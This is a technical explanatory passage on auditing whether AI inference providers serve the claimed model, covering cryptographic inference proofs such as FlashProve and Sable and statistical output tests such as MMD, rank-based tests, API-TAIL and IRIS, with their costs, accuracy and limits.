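Numbering the 5,120 columns of a matrix takes 13 binary digits. The protocol treats each digit as a separate variable and handles one per round. In each round, the provider sends a short polynomial. The auditor checks its values at 0 and 1 against the previous claim, then sets that digit to a random field element. The auditor therefore checks 13 short messages instead of computing a sum of thousands of terms. The chance of missing a false claim is at most the number of rounds times the polynomial's degree, divided by the size of the field. Sable draws the random elements from an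 extension field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which makes this chance negligible.

Two values are left to check: 16 for the weights and 9 for the activations that entered the layer. The provider can prove the first with the commitment because Sable encodes the weights with an error-correcting code before hashing them, so a few randomly chosen pieces are enough to confirm the value of the formula at any point. An earlier operation produced the activations, so the value 9 becomes the starting claim for the next sumcheck. Sable works backwards like this from the output through every layer to the prompt.

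### Rounding and softmax

Integers grow with each multiplication, so the model has to keep dividing and rounding them. Dividing 236 by 16 and rounding to the nearest integer gives 15. The provider can express this as a relation in the field: 236 + 8 = 16 × 15 + 4, where the remainder, 4, must be between 0 and 15. Without that limit, the provider could claim that the answer is 10, with a remainder of 84.

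A lookup argument enforces such conditions by showing that every value in a long list appears in a fixed table. Sable uses one called LogUp. Suppose the remainders in a proof are 4, 9 and 4. The provider commits to the counts (4 twice, 9 once), and the auditor picks a random number *Z* and checks that

1/(*Z* − 4) + 1/(*Z* − 9) + 1/(*Z* − 4) = 2/(*Z* − 4) + 1/(*Z* − 9).

A remainder of 84 would add the term 1/(*Z* − 84) to the left side, and no set of counts for the values 0 to 15 could then make the two sides equal unless *Z* happened to be one of a few particular numbers.

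The same method handles functions that have no simple formula in a field. Softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, needs powers of *e*, so Sable's table lists each possible input with its rounded result. The provider uses a random multiplier to combine each input and its output into one number, then shows that the number is in the table.

LogUp has its own wrap-around problem. If a forbidden value *a* appears exactly *p* times, its terms add up to *p*/(*Z* − *a*), which is zero in the field, so the check misses the forgery. This is a practical concern because a 16,384-token proof involves about 700 billion lookups and *p* is only about two billion. Sable prevents this by splitting the lookups into batches smaller than *p*.

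The accuracy lost by using the tables depends on the model. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) tested tables with 65,536 entries on small models such as GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA, and found that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, changed by less than 0.0001. Yoon and colleagues tested nine models, including Qwen2.5-14B, and found that the tables could become the largest source of lost quality. In several of the larger models, the loss came from the table for the inverse square root used in normalization, and a finer version of that table recovered nearly all of it.

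### Proving a whole reply without a conversation

So far the auditor has had to send random challenges and wait for answers. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes this exchange by having the provider compute each challenge as a hash of everything sent up to that point. Changing an earlier message changes the challenge, so the provider cannot first learn the challenge and then fit a false claim to it. The resulting proof is a file that anyone can check without contacting the provider.

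A dishonest provider can still try many false proofs in private, hoping that one produces a hash that lets it pass. Solberg puts Sable's error at 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, so even after 2⁶⁰ attempts (roughly a billion billion), the chance of success would be about one in nine trillion.

After generating a reply, the provider can run the prompt and reply through the model in a single pass and prove that each token follows from the text before it. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Encoding the token-by-token generation process in the proof would make the proof's size grow with the square of the reply's length or require compute-intensive simulation of memory.

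### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

Cryptographic proofs got their reputation for being impractical from the first attempts to apply them to language models. In 2024, ZKML took 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors to prove a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. zkLLM, published the same year by Sun, Li and Zhang, took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU for Llama-2-13B. *zkGPT* (2025), by Qu, Sun and colleagues, cut the time for GPT-2 to about 22 seconds. Gailly and colleagues, who have a competing system, describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as limited to particular components.

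*TopLoc* (2025), which proposes a statistical check that needs less computation, estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days. That is nearly 1,000 seconds per token, so the estimate seems to come from multiplying the time for one proof by the number of tokens. Proving the whole reply in one pass avoids this multiplication.

By late 2026, DeepProve, from the company Lagrange Labs and several universities, could use a single machine to prove about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. At that rate, proving a 1,000-token reply from Gemma 3 would take almost 12 minutes. Spreading the work over several machines raised the maximum to 1,855 tokens per minute. Checking a proof took between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

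FlashProve proves inference for a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a small part of the network, about 16 billion parameters. Anthropic published the system on 2 November 2026, and Rinberg, Allain and colleagues describe it in a technical report that has not been peer reviewed.

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores proves about 110 tokens per second. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each proof of a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread. Solberg notes that the speed was measured on batches of 24 requests. At that rate, a full batch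 of 1,024-token requests takes close to four minutes, so a customer would wait far longer than the nine seconds you get by dividing one request's tokens by the throughput.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic's report compares this with VerInf, an earlier system that needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

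Sable appeared in the same month. On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU, it proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Solberg puts the cost of the shorter proof at 6.4 cents at public GPU rates. That proof is 134.8 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Unlike Maverick, Qwen2.5-32B uses all its parameters for every token. Sable proves the same number of tokens, 4,096, in 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B and in 84.7 seconds for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

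Both systems take far longer to prove a reply than a server takes to compute it, but their published ratios are not comparable. Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in Solberg's serving engine. That engine takes about 2.7 times as long to read prompts as a standard 8-bit engine on the same GPU, so the ratio to ordinary serving would be higher. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve uses about 72 times the GPU time of a standard engine on average and 94 times at the heaviest load. Solberg finds that FlashProve takes about as long per token and active parameter as Sable does on dense models. FlashProve also hides the weights.

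NanoZK's proofs are small but slow to generate. It proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes, and a complete proof for a 12-layer model is about 83 kilobytes. Proving a single block of width 128 took 94 seconds on a CPU. For the full width of GPT-2, Wang gives only a projection of about 68 seconds per block on a GPU, or 14 minutes for the whole model.

*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs from reusable parts so that a new model does not need a new design. Attestable, a start-up, announced in August 2026 that it had made proofs for inference practical. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results, and Infobae reports that the company has not published its code, so outsiders cannot confirm the claim.

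### What each proof leaves out

A proof covers exactly the statement its designers wrote down. FlashProve and Sable make quite different statements.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens checked | by default, one | every generated token |
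| Random sampling | not proved | proved |
| Stopping rule | not proved | proved |
| Weights stay secret | yes | no |

Under FlashProve's default policy, as Solberg describes it, a proof shows only that one token is the model's most probable continuation of the preceding text. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Neither policy covers random sampling, which most services use. A provider could also cut a reply short to save computation, and the shortened reply would pass as a complete one.

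Sable covers both points. The customer supplies a random number, and the software hashes it with the prompt, the settings and the commitment to the weights to get the seed for sampling. The proof then shows that each token follows from the model's probabilities and that seed, and that the reply ended at a stop token or at the agreed maximum length. DeepProve covers all the generated tokens, but its code repository's README describes a proof that ends with the most probable next token, which suggests that DeepProve does not handle random sampling.

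Sable's main shortcoming is that its proofs are not zero-knowledge. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that its statement is true, but each Sable proof also discloses a small random portion of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that a customer could reconstruct the entire model after about 19,000 proofs. The current version therefore suits only open-weight models.

FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. Secret weights also bring back the problem with commitments to closed models. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack, published in 2026 by Gong, Liu and Li, in which a provider commits to a model of the advertised size whose weights are mostly zeros or follow a simple pattern. Every reply comes from the committed weights and the proof is valid, but the provider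 has done only a fraction of the expected computation.

Hidden text is another gap. Besides hidden reasoning, many commercial services add a system prompt that the customer never sees. Sable requires the auditor to receive every token, and its check rejects a proof over text with a hidden beginning. Song says that the earlier systems, including FlashProve, do not handle hidden prompts or hidden reasoning either. None of these systems could therefore expose an inflated count of hidden tokens, although Sable establishes the number of tokens when the customer can see them all.

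### The price in accuracy

The integer model differs somewhat from the one the developer released. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gives the same most probable next token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity is 8.3% higher than the 16-bit model's, compared with 0.7% higher for an ordinary 8-bit version. Solberg traces about a third of the gap to the 8-bit numbers used in attention. Wider numbers would close that part of the gap but add an estimated 30 to 68% to the proving time.

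The loss on practical tasks is smaller. On two Qwen3 models, Sable's scores are within 1.6 percentage points of the 16-bit versions' on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Standard 8-bit versions are within 0.5 points on GSM8K. Solberg notes that FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks. FlashProve's most probable token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

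An agreement rate of 86.3% is too low for a provider to serve the 16-bit model and attach a proof about the integer one. If mismatches were independent, the two models' greedy replies would agree on all of the first 20 tokens only about one time in twenty. Solberg therefore requires the provider to serve the integer model itself. Solberg's engine generates text about as fast as a standard 8-bit engine for a single request, and at 79% of that engine's speed for 32 requests at once.

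This is awkward for a customer worried about undisclosed quantization, because a valid proof shows that the provider served a quantized model. Sable stores its weights in 8 bits, and FlashProve uses Maverick weights from a third party's 4-bit release. The quantization is public and fixed, and the customer can test its quality in advance, but nobody has yet shown a comparable proof for the 16-bit floating-point model that many providers advertise.

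Song argues that if a provider keeps serving floating-point replies anyway, some honest replies would have no valid proof because the two versions disagree, and an auditor could not distinguish these failures from cheating. The failures would also depend on the model's hidden activations, so a customer who sent enough requests could learn something about the activations by seeing which replies lacked proofs. Song proposes checking the original floating-point operations within a proven tolerance, on a random sample of the computation. The paper is a single-author preprint by an independent researcher promoting a rival design, but the objection follows directly from the mismatch rates above.

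Serving the integer model avoids that problem unless an input produces an intermediate value outside its permitted range. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of real text and 160 deliberately strange sequences. A provider who knows the weights might still be able to construct one.

### How much the software matters

On paper, the protocol's security rests on cryptographic assumptions alone. In practice, the auditor also relies on the program that checks the proof, and a small mistake in that program can let a forged proof pass. One of Solberg's tests forges a score in the part of a mixture-of-experts model that chooses the experts. Sable rejects the forgery because it limits a certain shift to 14, but it would have accepted the forgery with a limit of 15.

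Anthropic's team addressed this risk by writing FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They built a slow reference verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and both gave the same result on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, and people still have to compare them by hand. Errors in the program that generates proofs are less dangerous, since a sound verifier rejects bad proofs.

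Auditors who use cryptographic proofs have an advantage over those who rely on attested hardware. The verifier is open source and runs on an ordinary computer, so independent groups can inspect it or write their own, which they cannot do with the inside of an Intel processor.

### Where proofs are still impractical

Guo and colleagues gave cryptographic proofs a failing mark for efficiency, and that judgment still holds for a provider that wants to prove every reply. Proving a reply takes 41 to 94 times as much computation as generating it, so a provider with 1,000 busy GPUs would need tens of thousands more. Proofs are also too slow for live conversation, because a customer would wait minutes for a proof of a reply that took seconds to generate.

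Cryptographic proof is now practical for an auditor who needs proofs of particular replies. A researcher who wants evidence that a benchmark result came from Qwen2.5-32B can get it in a minute and a half for a few cents, if the host serves Sable's integer version of the model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, singles out proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. If a provider proved only one reply in a hundred, FlashProve's average overhead relative to inference would fall from 7,200% to about 72%, though the guarantee would then depend on how the auditor chooses the sample.

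Closed frontier models are the hardest case, and customers have no other way to check them without trusting hardware. An audit of such a model must keep the weights secret while handling long texts, random sampling and hidden reasoning. FlashProve hides the weights but stops at 1,024 tokens. Sable reaches 16,384 tokens but reveals the weights, and at that length it uses 72 of its GPU's 96 gibibytes of memory. Solberg thinks Sable could be made zero-knowledge by combining standard techniques, but that the combination still needs its own analysis. FlashProve has no deployment date, and UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to adopt it.

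## The case for testing outputs alone

Attested hardware and cryptographic proofs both need the provider's cooperation. The provider has to run particular chips for the first or serve an integer version of the model for the second, and then hand over evidence. An output-only test needs only the model's replies, so anyone with an account can run one today, without the provider's permission and regardless of its chips or serving software.

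Output-only tests found the eleven deviating Llama endpoints in 2024 and the mislabelled shadow APIs in 2026. They are also cheap. In the 2024 audit, Gao and colleagues paid 93 cents to run the costliest of their three sets of prompts on the most expensive endpoint, and less than two cents in total to run all three sets on the cheapest.

The auditor still needs genuine replies for comparison. For an open-weight model, these come from a local copy. For a closed model, they can come from the developer's own API, or from the same endpoint at an earlier date if the auditor only wants to know whether the service has changed.

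### Checks that don't work well

Cai and colleagues tested the most obvious checks in 2025, and most failed. Asking a model what it is yields at best a family name and a developer. Questions about its size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama made the answers even less reliable.

Benchmarks were little better at detecting quantization. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at its original precision and 77.8% in FP8. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the FP8 copy scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%. Quantization lowered the smaller Llama-3-8B's score on a mathematics benchmark by five points, but a provider that keeps its sampling settings secret can blame a gap like that on the settings.

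Cai and colleagues also asked several services for greedy replies, in which the model always picks its most probable token, and compared them with local runs of the same models. Over 100 prompts, the replies never matched exactly.

Finally, they trained classifiers to tell a model's replies from those of its 8-bit copies, using 10,000 replies from each version. Across four models and four types of classifier, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Other researchers had earlier used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

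These classifiers judged one reply at a time. Statistical tests use averages over hundreds of replies, which may reveal a shift too small to notice in a single reply.

### Comparing two sets of replies

Model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues introduced, compares a sample of the provider's replies with a sample from the claimed model. It measures the gap with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let *y* and *y*′ be two independent replies from the claimed model, *z* and *z*′ two from the provider, and *k* a score for how similar two replies are. Then

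MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)],

where E denotes an average. If replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources do, the result is positive. If the two sources are identical, it is zero.

Suppose every reply is one word, and *k* is 1 if two replies match and 0 if they don't. The claimed model says "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, and the provider's system says "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. Two replies from the claimed model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two from the provider with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. For longer replies, Gao and colleagues set *k* to the number of positions where two replies to the same prompt have the same token.

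Even an honest provider's sample will differ a little from the auditor's by chance. A permutation test shows how large a chance difference can be:

1. Compute the MMD between the two samples.
2. Pool all the replies, shuffle them and split them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the MMD between these groups, and repeat the shuffle many times, for example 1,000.
4. Find the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the original. This share is the p-value, and the auditor rejects the provider's claim if it is below the chosen false-positive rate.

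If both samples come from the same model, the labels "provider" and "auditor" carry no information, so the real split should look like any random one. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues instead drew many fresh pairs of samples from the claimed model, which takes more computation but can give the test more power.

Counting matches position by position misses some differences. For example, suppose one model answers "A A" or "B B" with equal probability, and another answers "A B" or "B A" with equal probability. Both tokens are equally common at each position in both models, so the MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer. A score that counts only identical replies would detect the difference, but 50-token replies almost never repeat exactly, so the test would need far more samples.

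The test's median power was 77.4%, but its power varied widely between models. With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, it detected 8-bit copies of both 70-billion-weight Llama models every time. It detected an 8-bit Llama-3 8B 79% of the time, Mistral 7B 30%, Llama-3.1 8B 8% and Gemma-2 9B 6%, which was the same as the false-positive rate. Complete model substitution was much easier to detect. Even when the test compared characters instead of tokens, which makes it weaker, it detected every swap between models of different families and 75% of swaps between Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B, the kind of substitution that would save a provider the most money.

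### Ranking replies against the claimed model

Sending the same prompt ten times costs money and looks unusual. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that sends each prompt only once and gets the other replies it needs from the auditor's own copy of the model.

The test first gives each reply a score. At each position in the reply, the claimed model ranks all the tokens in its vocabulary from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply. A three-token reply with ranks 1, 1 and 4 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3 = 0.46. Zhu and colleagues compared five scores and found that this one best distinguished a model from its altered versions.

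The auditor then generates replies to the same prompt locally, typically 100, and finds the share that score lower than the provider's reply, breaking ties at random. If 30 of the 100 score lower, the provider's reply has a percentile of 0.30. If the provider runs the claimed model, its reply is another draw from the same distribution, so over many prompts the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute model that picks improbable tokens too often would push them towards 1.

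The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are. With *n* percentiles sorted from smallest to largest, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, it computes

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)².

With two prompts, the ideal percentiles of 0.25 and 0.75 give ω² = 0.04, while percentiles of 0.85 and 0.95 give 0.44. A real audit uses many more prompts and rejects the claim if an honest provider would get a value at least as large as the observed one in fewer than 5% of audits.

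Zhu and colleagues report that their test had more power than the MMD test for the same number of API calls in every setting they tried, including quantization, fine-tuning, hidden system prompts and complete substitution. One of their cases was a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B, which Gao and colleagues had detected only 12% of the time. However, the auditor has to generate about 100 replies locally for each API call.

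### Using log probabilities

If an API returns log probabilities, they give the auditor much more information than the tokens alone. The auditor can feed the provider's reply into a local copy of the model and compare the two probabilities for each token, which gives 500 comparisons for a 500-token reply. If the provider reports a probability of 0.62 for a token, rounding could explain a local value of 0.61 but probably not one of 0.30.

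Cai and colleagues ran the same models on two kinds of GPU and with different serving software, and found that the log probabilities of the first 20 tokens differed between set-ups. The researchers call log-probability comparison the strongest software technique, but say it is not accurate enough. Their experiment measured how much set-ups running the same model vary, so it does not give a detection rate for quantized copies. The method also requires an API that returns log probabilities.

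### Why mixing in genuine replies defeats these tests

Cai and colleagues tested how well mixing hides a substitution by simulating a provider that served Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B but sent some requests to 8-bit copies. The MMD test detected full replacement of these models well. When only 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit copy, its power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-positive rate, so it did no better than chance.

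The formula for the MMD explains the collapse. Suppose the provider sends a share ρ of its requests to a substitute with distribution *R* and the rest to the claimed model, so *Q* = (1 − ρ)*P* + ρ*R*. With the position-by-position score, the MMD is the squared distance between two lists of frequencies, μ_P and μ_Q, which record how often each token appears at each position. Mixing the replies mixes the frequencies in the same proportions, so

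MMD(*P*, *Q*) = ‖μ_P − (1 − ρ)μ_P − ρμ_R‖² = ρ²‖μ_P − μ_R‖² = ρ² MMD(*P*, *R*).

In the yes-or-no example, complete substitution gave an MMD of 0.08. If the provider substitutes only one reply in ten, 78% of the replies are "yes" instead of 80%, and the MMD is 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008, a hundred times smaller.

Random error in a frequency measured over *N* replies is roughly proportional to 1/√*N*, so its square is roughly proportional to 1/*N*. Keeping a signal of size ρ² above that noise requires *N* to grow in proportion to 1/ρ². If 250 replies are just enough to detect complete substitution, the auditor needs about 6,250 when the substituted share is 20% and 25,000 when it is 10%. The rank-based test has the same weakness, because ω² also adds up squared differences. The provider's savings shrink only in proportion to ρ, so at a 20% share it keeps a fifth of the savings while the signal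 falls to a twenty-fifth.

### Looking for improbable replies

The ρ² rule applies to tests that compare averages. An auditor can use fewer requests if the substitute sometimes writes a reply that the claimed model would almost never write. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call such a reply a tell and calculate how much it helps. If the substitute produces a tell with probability *q*, each request produces one with probability at least ρ*q*. The chance of seeing none in *m* requests is at most (1 − ρ*q*)^*m*, so about ln(1/δ)/(ρ*q*) requests are enough to keep the chance of a miss below δ. With *q* = 0.5, ρ = 10% and δ = 5%, that is 60 requests. If ρ falls to 1%, the number rises tenfold to 600, whereas a test that compares averages would need a hundred times as many requests as before.

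The auditor also has to know how rarely the claimed model itself produces a tell, and measuring this takes many genuine replies. According to Zhang, Zhang and Qin, even if 1,000 genuine replies contain no tells, the auditor can guarantee a 5% false-positive rate for only 16 requests. With 10,000 such replies, the limit is 166. A substitute that closely resembles the claimed model may have no tells, and the researchers prove that no test can then avoid the 1/ρ² scaling.

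### Allowing for undisclosed settings

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for improbable replies and also deals with a second problem. Honest providers often don't disclose their sampling settings, which change the replies. The most important setting is temperature, *T*. The serving software divides every logit by *T* before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most probable tokens. For two tokens with logits 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at *T* = 1, but 0.88 and 0.12 at *T* = 0.5. Providers may also penalise tokens that have already appeared, exclude improbable ones or add a system prompt.

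Gao and colleagues found temperature differences easy to detect, so their test would flag honest hosts when the provider's temperature is unknown. To avoid this, the auditor has to treat a range of settings as honest, which makes the older tests far less sensitive. When Mei and colleagues calibrated adapted versions of the MMD and rank-based tests on such a range, neither ever detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

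Their own test, API-TAIL, runs the claimed model over each reply and measures surprisal, the negative logarithm of each token's probability. The model's probabilities also determine how much surprisal to expect and how much it should vary. The score for a reply is

*z* = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation.

If the model expects a total of 40 with a standard deviation of 5, and the reply comes to 58, then *z* = 3.6. The audit has four steps:

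1. Compute *z* for every reply at each of 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80.
2. Choose the temperature at which the scores add up to as close to zero as possible. This absorbs changes that affect the whole batch, such as the provider's choice of temperature.
3. Count the replies that still have *z* above 3.
4. Flag the provider if the count exceeds a threshold. To set it, the auditor simulates honest audits locally under 16 to 19 plausible configurations, finds the count that each exceeds at most 5% of the time, and takes the highest.

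In the tests, the thresholds ranged from five to eight replies out of 200. A few very unlikely replies can push a substitute's count over the threshold even if the average hardly changes.

Mei and colleagues first checked for false alarms on 26 apparently honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. The false-positive rate was at most 6.9% on each. They then mixed genuine replies with actual outputs from cheaper or older models. The table gives the power for different shares of substituted replies. "Short" replies had at most 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and "long" ones had up to 400 tokens at the provider's default settings.

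| Claimed model and substitute | Replies | 5% share, 200 requests | 10% share, 200 requests | 25% share, 200 requests | 10% share, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | short | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | long | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by Gemma-4-26B-A4B | short | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| | long | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
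| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by Qwen3.6-27B from another host | short | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| | long | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | short | 11% | 42% | 78% | 71% |
| | long | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

For most substitutes, this is a large improvement on the 2025 results. An audit of 200 requests cost at most 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a GPU. The main exception is Qwen3.6-27B, in the last row, which is the previous release of the claimed model. When it ran on its developer's platform and wrote long replies, the test almost never detected it, even at a 25% share.

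The false-positive rate also depends on the list of honest configurations, because an auditor who leaves out a setting that an honest host uses may accuse that host. When Mei and colleagues removed configurations that penalize repeated tokens, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time on short replies. Another endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

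API-TAIL does little to detect undisclosed quantization. Its list of honest configurations includes lower-precision copies of the model, and the endpoints that served 4-bit weights passed the test when replies were short. When replies were long, the test flagged 4-bit Gemma endpoints in 2% to 53% of audits, but some of these endpoints also did not apply the requested temperature or added a system prompt, so precision may not have been the cause.

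Mei and colleagues work for TokenRhythm Technologies, and all of these results come from their own trials. But they fixed the configurations and thresholds before scoring any of the collected replies, which makes it less likely that they tuned the test to the data.

### Asking for random strings

The rank-based test and API-TAIL require the claimed model's weights. Zhang, Zhang and Qin's IRIS needs only a trusted endpoint for comparison, so it can also check a reseller of a closed model against the developer's API.

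IRIS repeatedly prompts a model for random output, such as 16 bits or eight digits. Language models are bad at this, and their biases differ. For example, one may produce certain opening digits too often, and another may produce too few long runs of the same bit. IRIS converts each reply into 179 measurements, such as how often each symbol appears and which symbols follow which. A classifier trained on replies from known models then estimates how likely it is that the reply came from the claimed model. Before the audit begins, a small pilot study determines how many queries to send.

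In one experiment, the researchers changed a single thing about an endpoint and sent 80 queries, with a nominal false-positive rate of 1%.

| Change, applied to every request | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Slightly different temperature | 8% |
| Much higher temperature | 30% |
| Temperature of zero | 60% |
| Reasoning effort changed between minimal and high | 61% |
| Different base model | 78% |

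Zhang, Zhang and Qin emphasise the contrast between 78% and 8%, since an auditor wants to detect a new model and ignore a small adjustment. The rows between those two make a positive result harder to interpret, because a different base model is not much more likely to trigger one than a change in reasoning effort. The researchers consider a change in reasoning effort harmless because the customer can see it in the token count. But some customers would probably want to know about it, as suggested by the shadow APIs that may have switched off Gemini's reasoning.

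The 78% comes from only three models and a test designed for partial substitution. For complete substitution, IRIS instead averages the evidence over all replies. With 17 commercial models and eight queries, a batch from a substitute looked more suspicious than a genuine batch 99% of the time.

Partial substitution was harder to detect. Those 17 models form 272 pairs of a claimed model and a substitute. The researchers excluded 54 pairs because their replies were too similar, often because the models were closely related. For the other 218, 80 queries detected a 30% share 85% of the time, a 10% share 30% of the time and a 5% share 11% of the time. The average false-positive rate was 1.7%, but for one pair it reached 56%. A stricter version of the test reduced that to 39%, but detected a 30% share only 78% of the time. IRIS's advance estimates of how many queries it needs were also too low.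 The researchers aimed to detect a 30% share 90% of the time, but only 18% of the pairs reached that rate.

Random strings can reveal quantization that ordinary text does not. In a trial with small Qwen3 models, IRIS flagged a single reply from a 4-bit copy 35% of the time for the 0.6-billion-weight model and every time for the 4-billion-weight one. It also compared hosts of the same open-weight model and found differences in 14 of 15 pairs, though some of the hosts advertised the same precision. The method is therefore sensitive, but an auditor who accepts only one host's behaviour as genuine would reject many others that may be running the right weights.

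### Prompts that resemble ordinary traffic

A provider could recognise well-known benchmark questions, or a few prompts repeated many times, and send them to the genuine model.

Zhu and colleagues argue that audit prompts should therefore look like ordinary user traffic, and they designed their test to use each prompt only once. API-TAIL works the same way, with prompts taken from real chat logs, programming and mathematics. An auditor could in principle also apply API-TAIL to replies that a customer has already received in normal use. The provider would then have no special traffic to recognise and could pass only by serving that customer the genuine model most of the time.

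IRIS audits are easier for a provider to recognise, since few customers ask for random bits. Its developers suggest adding the request to an ordinary task, for example by asking the model to begin its answer with a few random digits. They tested various disguises and could still identify the models from the replies, but they acknowledge that they have not solved the problem of a provider that can recognise the purpose of a request however it is worded.

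### What outputs alone cannot show

Output-only tests compare behaviour, so they cannot distinguish two systems that behave alike. The MMD test flagged the 8-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B no more often than the original. More samples or better prompts may separate such a pair, but a passed test never proves that the provider used particular weights or a particular precision. A customer who paid for 16-bit inference may care about the precision even if the replies look the same.

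A pass also covers only the kinds of prompts the auditor sent. Suppose someone has retrained the model to recommend one company's products, but only when a user asks about mortgages. An audit with no questions about mortgages would miss this change, however many replies it collected.

The tests also cannot show which model wrote an individual reply. They detect patterns over dozens or hundreds of replies, so if a provider uses a different model for one reply in twenty, even an audit that detects the substitution usually cannot identify the affected replies. A customer who needs to know whether the advertised model wrote a particular medical summary must get more information from the provider. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes the MMD and rank-based tests, which check only the distribution of replies, from tests in which the auditor and the provider share the random seed used for sampling. The tests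 described here would also fail to detect a provider inflating its count of hidden reasoning tokens.

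## The case for comparison with a reference run

An auditor who holds the claimed model's weights can learn much more from a reply if the provider supplies a little extra information, such as the random seed used in sampling or a few bytes that record the model's internal state. The auditor then runs the same model over the same text and checks whether the results match the provider's. This can reveal some deviations within a single reply, whereas output-only tests need dozens or hundreds of replies.

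### Checking in one pass

To generate 500 tokens, a model has to run 500 times, because each token depends on the previous one. Each run reads all the weights from the GPU's memory, which is 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, and the arithmetic units are idle for most of that run. An auditor already has all 500 tokens, so they can feed the prompt and the reply through the model together. This single pass reads the weights once and gives the logits at every position.

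The pass takes about as much arithmetic as generation, so the saving depends on how inefficiently the provider generates. Providers reduce this inefficiency by generating replies for many customers at once, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. *DiFR*, by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, cites a three- to fivefold throughput gain in practice.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) claims that checking a reply takes only about 1% as much GPU time as generating it. The paper's formula sets that ratio equal to the prompt's share of the text, which would make it 80% in the paper's own timing test. In that test, checking a 128-token reply took 33 milliseconds and generating it took 1,278, a ratio of 2.6%. Ten milliseconds per token for a seven-billion-weight model suggests that the server was handling one request at a time, which is the least efficient way to generate. For a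 busy provider, generating probably takes three to five times as much GPU time as checking.

Using the finished text also stops small errors from spreading. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that freely generated replies from two 16-bit versions of one model differed in length by up to 236 tokens. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that feeding in a fixed text avoids this because both copies see the same preceding tokens at every position, so an early disagreement cannot cause a later one.

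### Predicting each token from a shared seed

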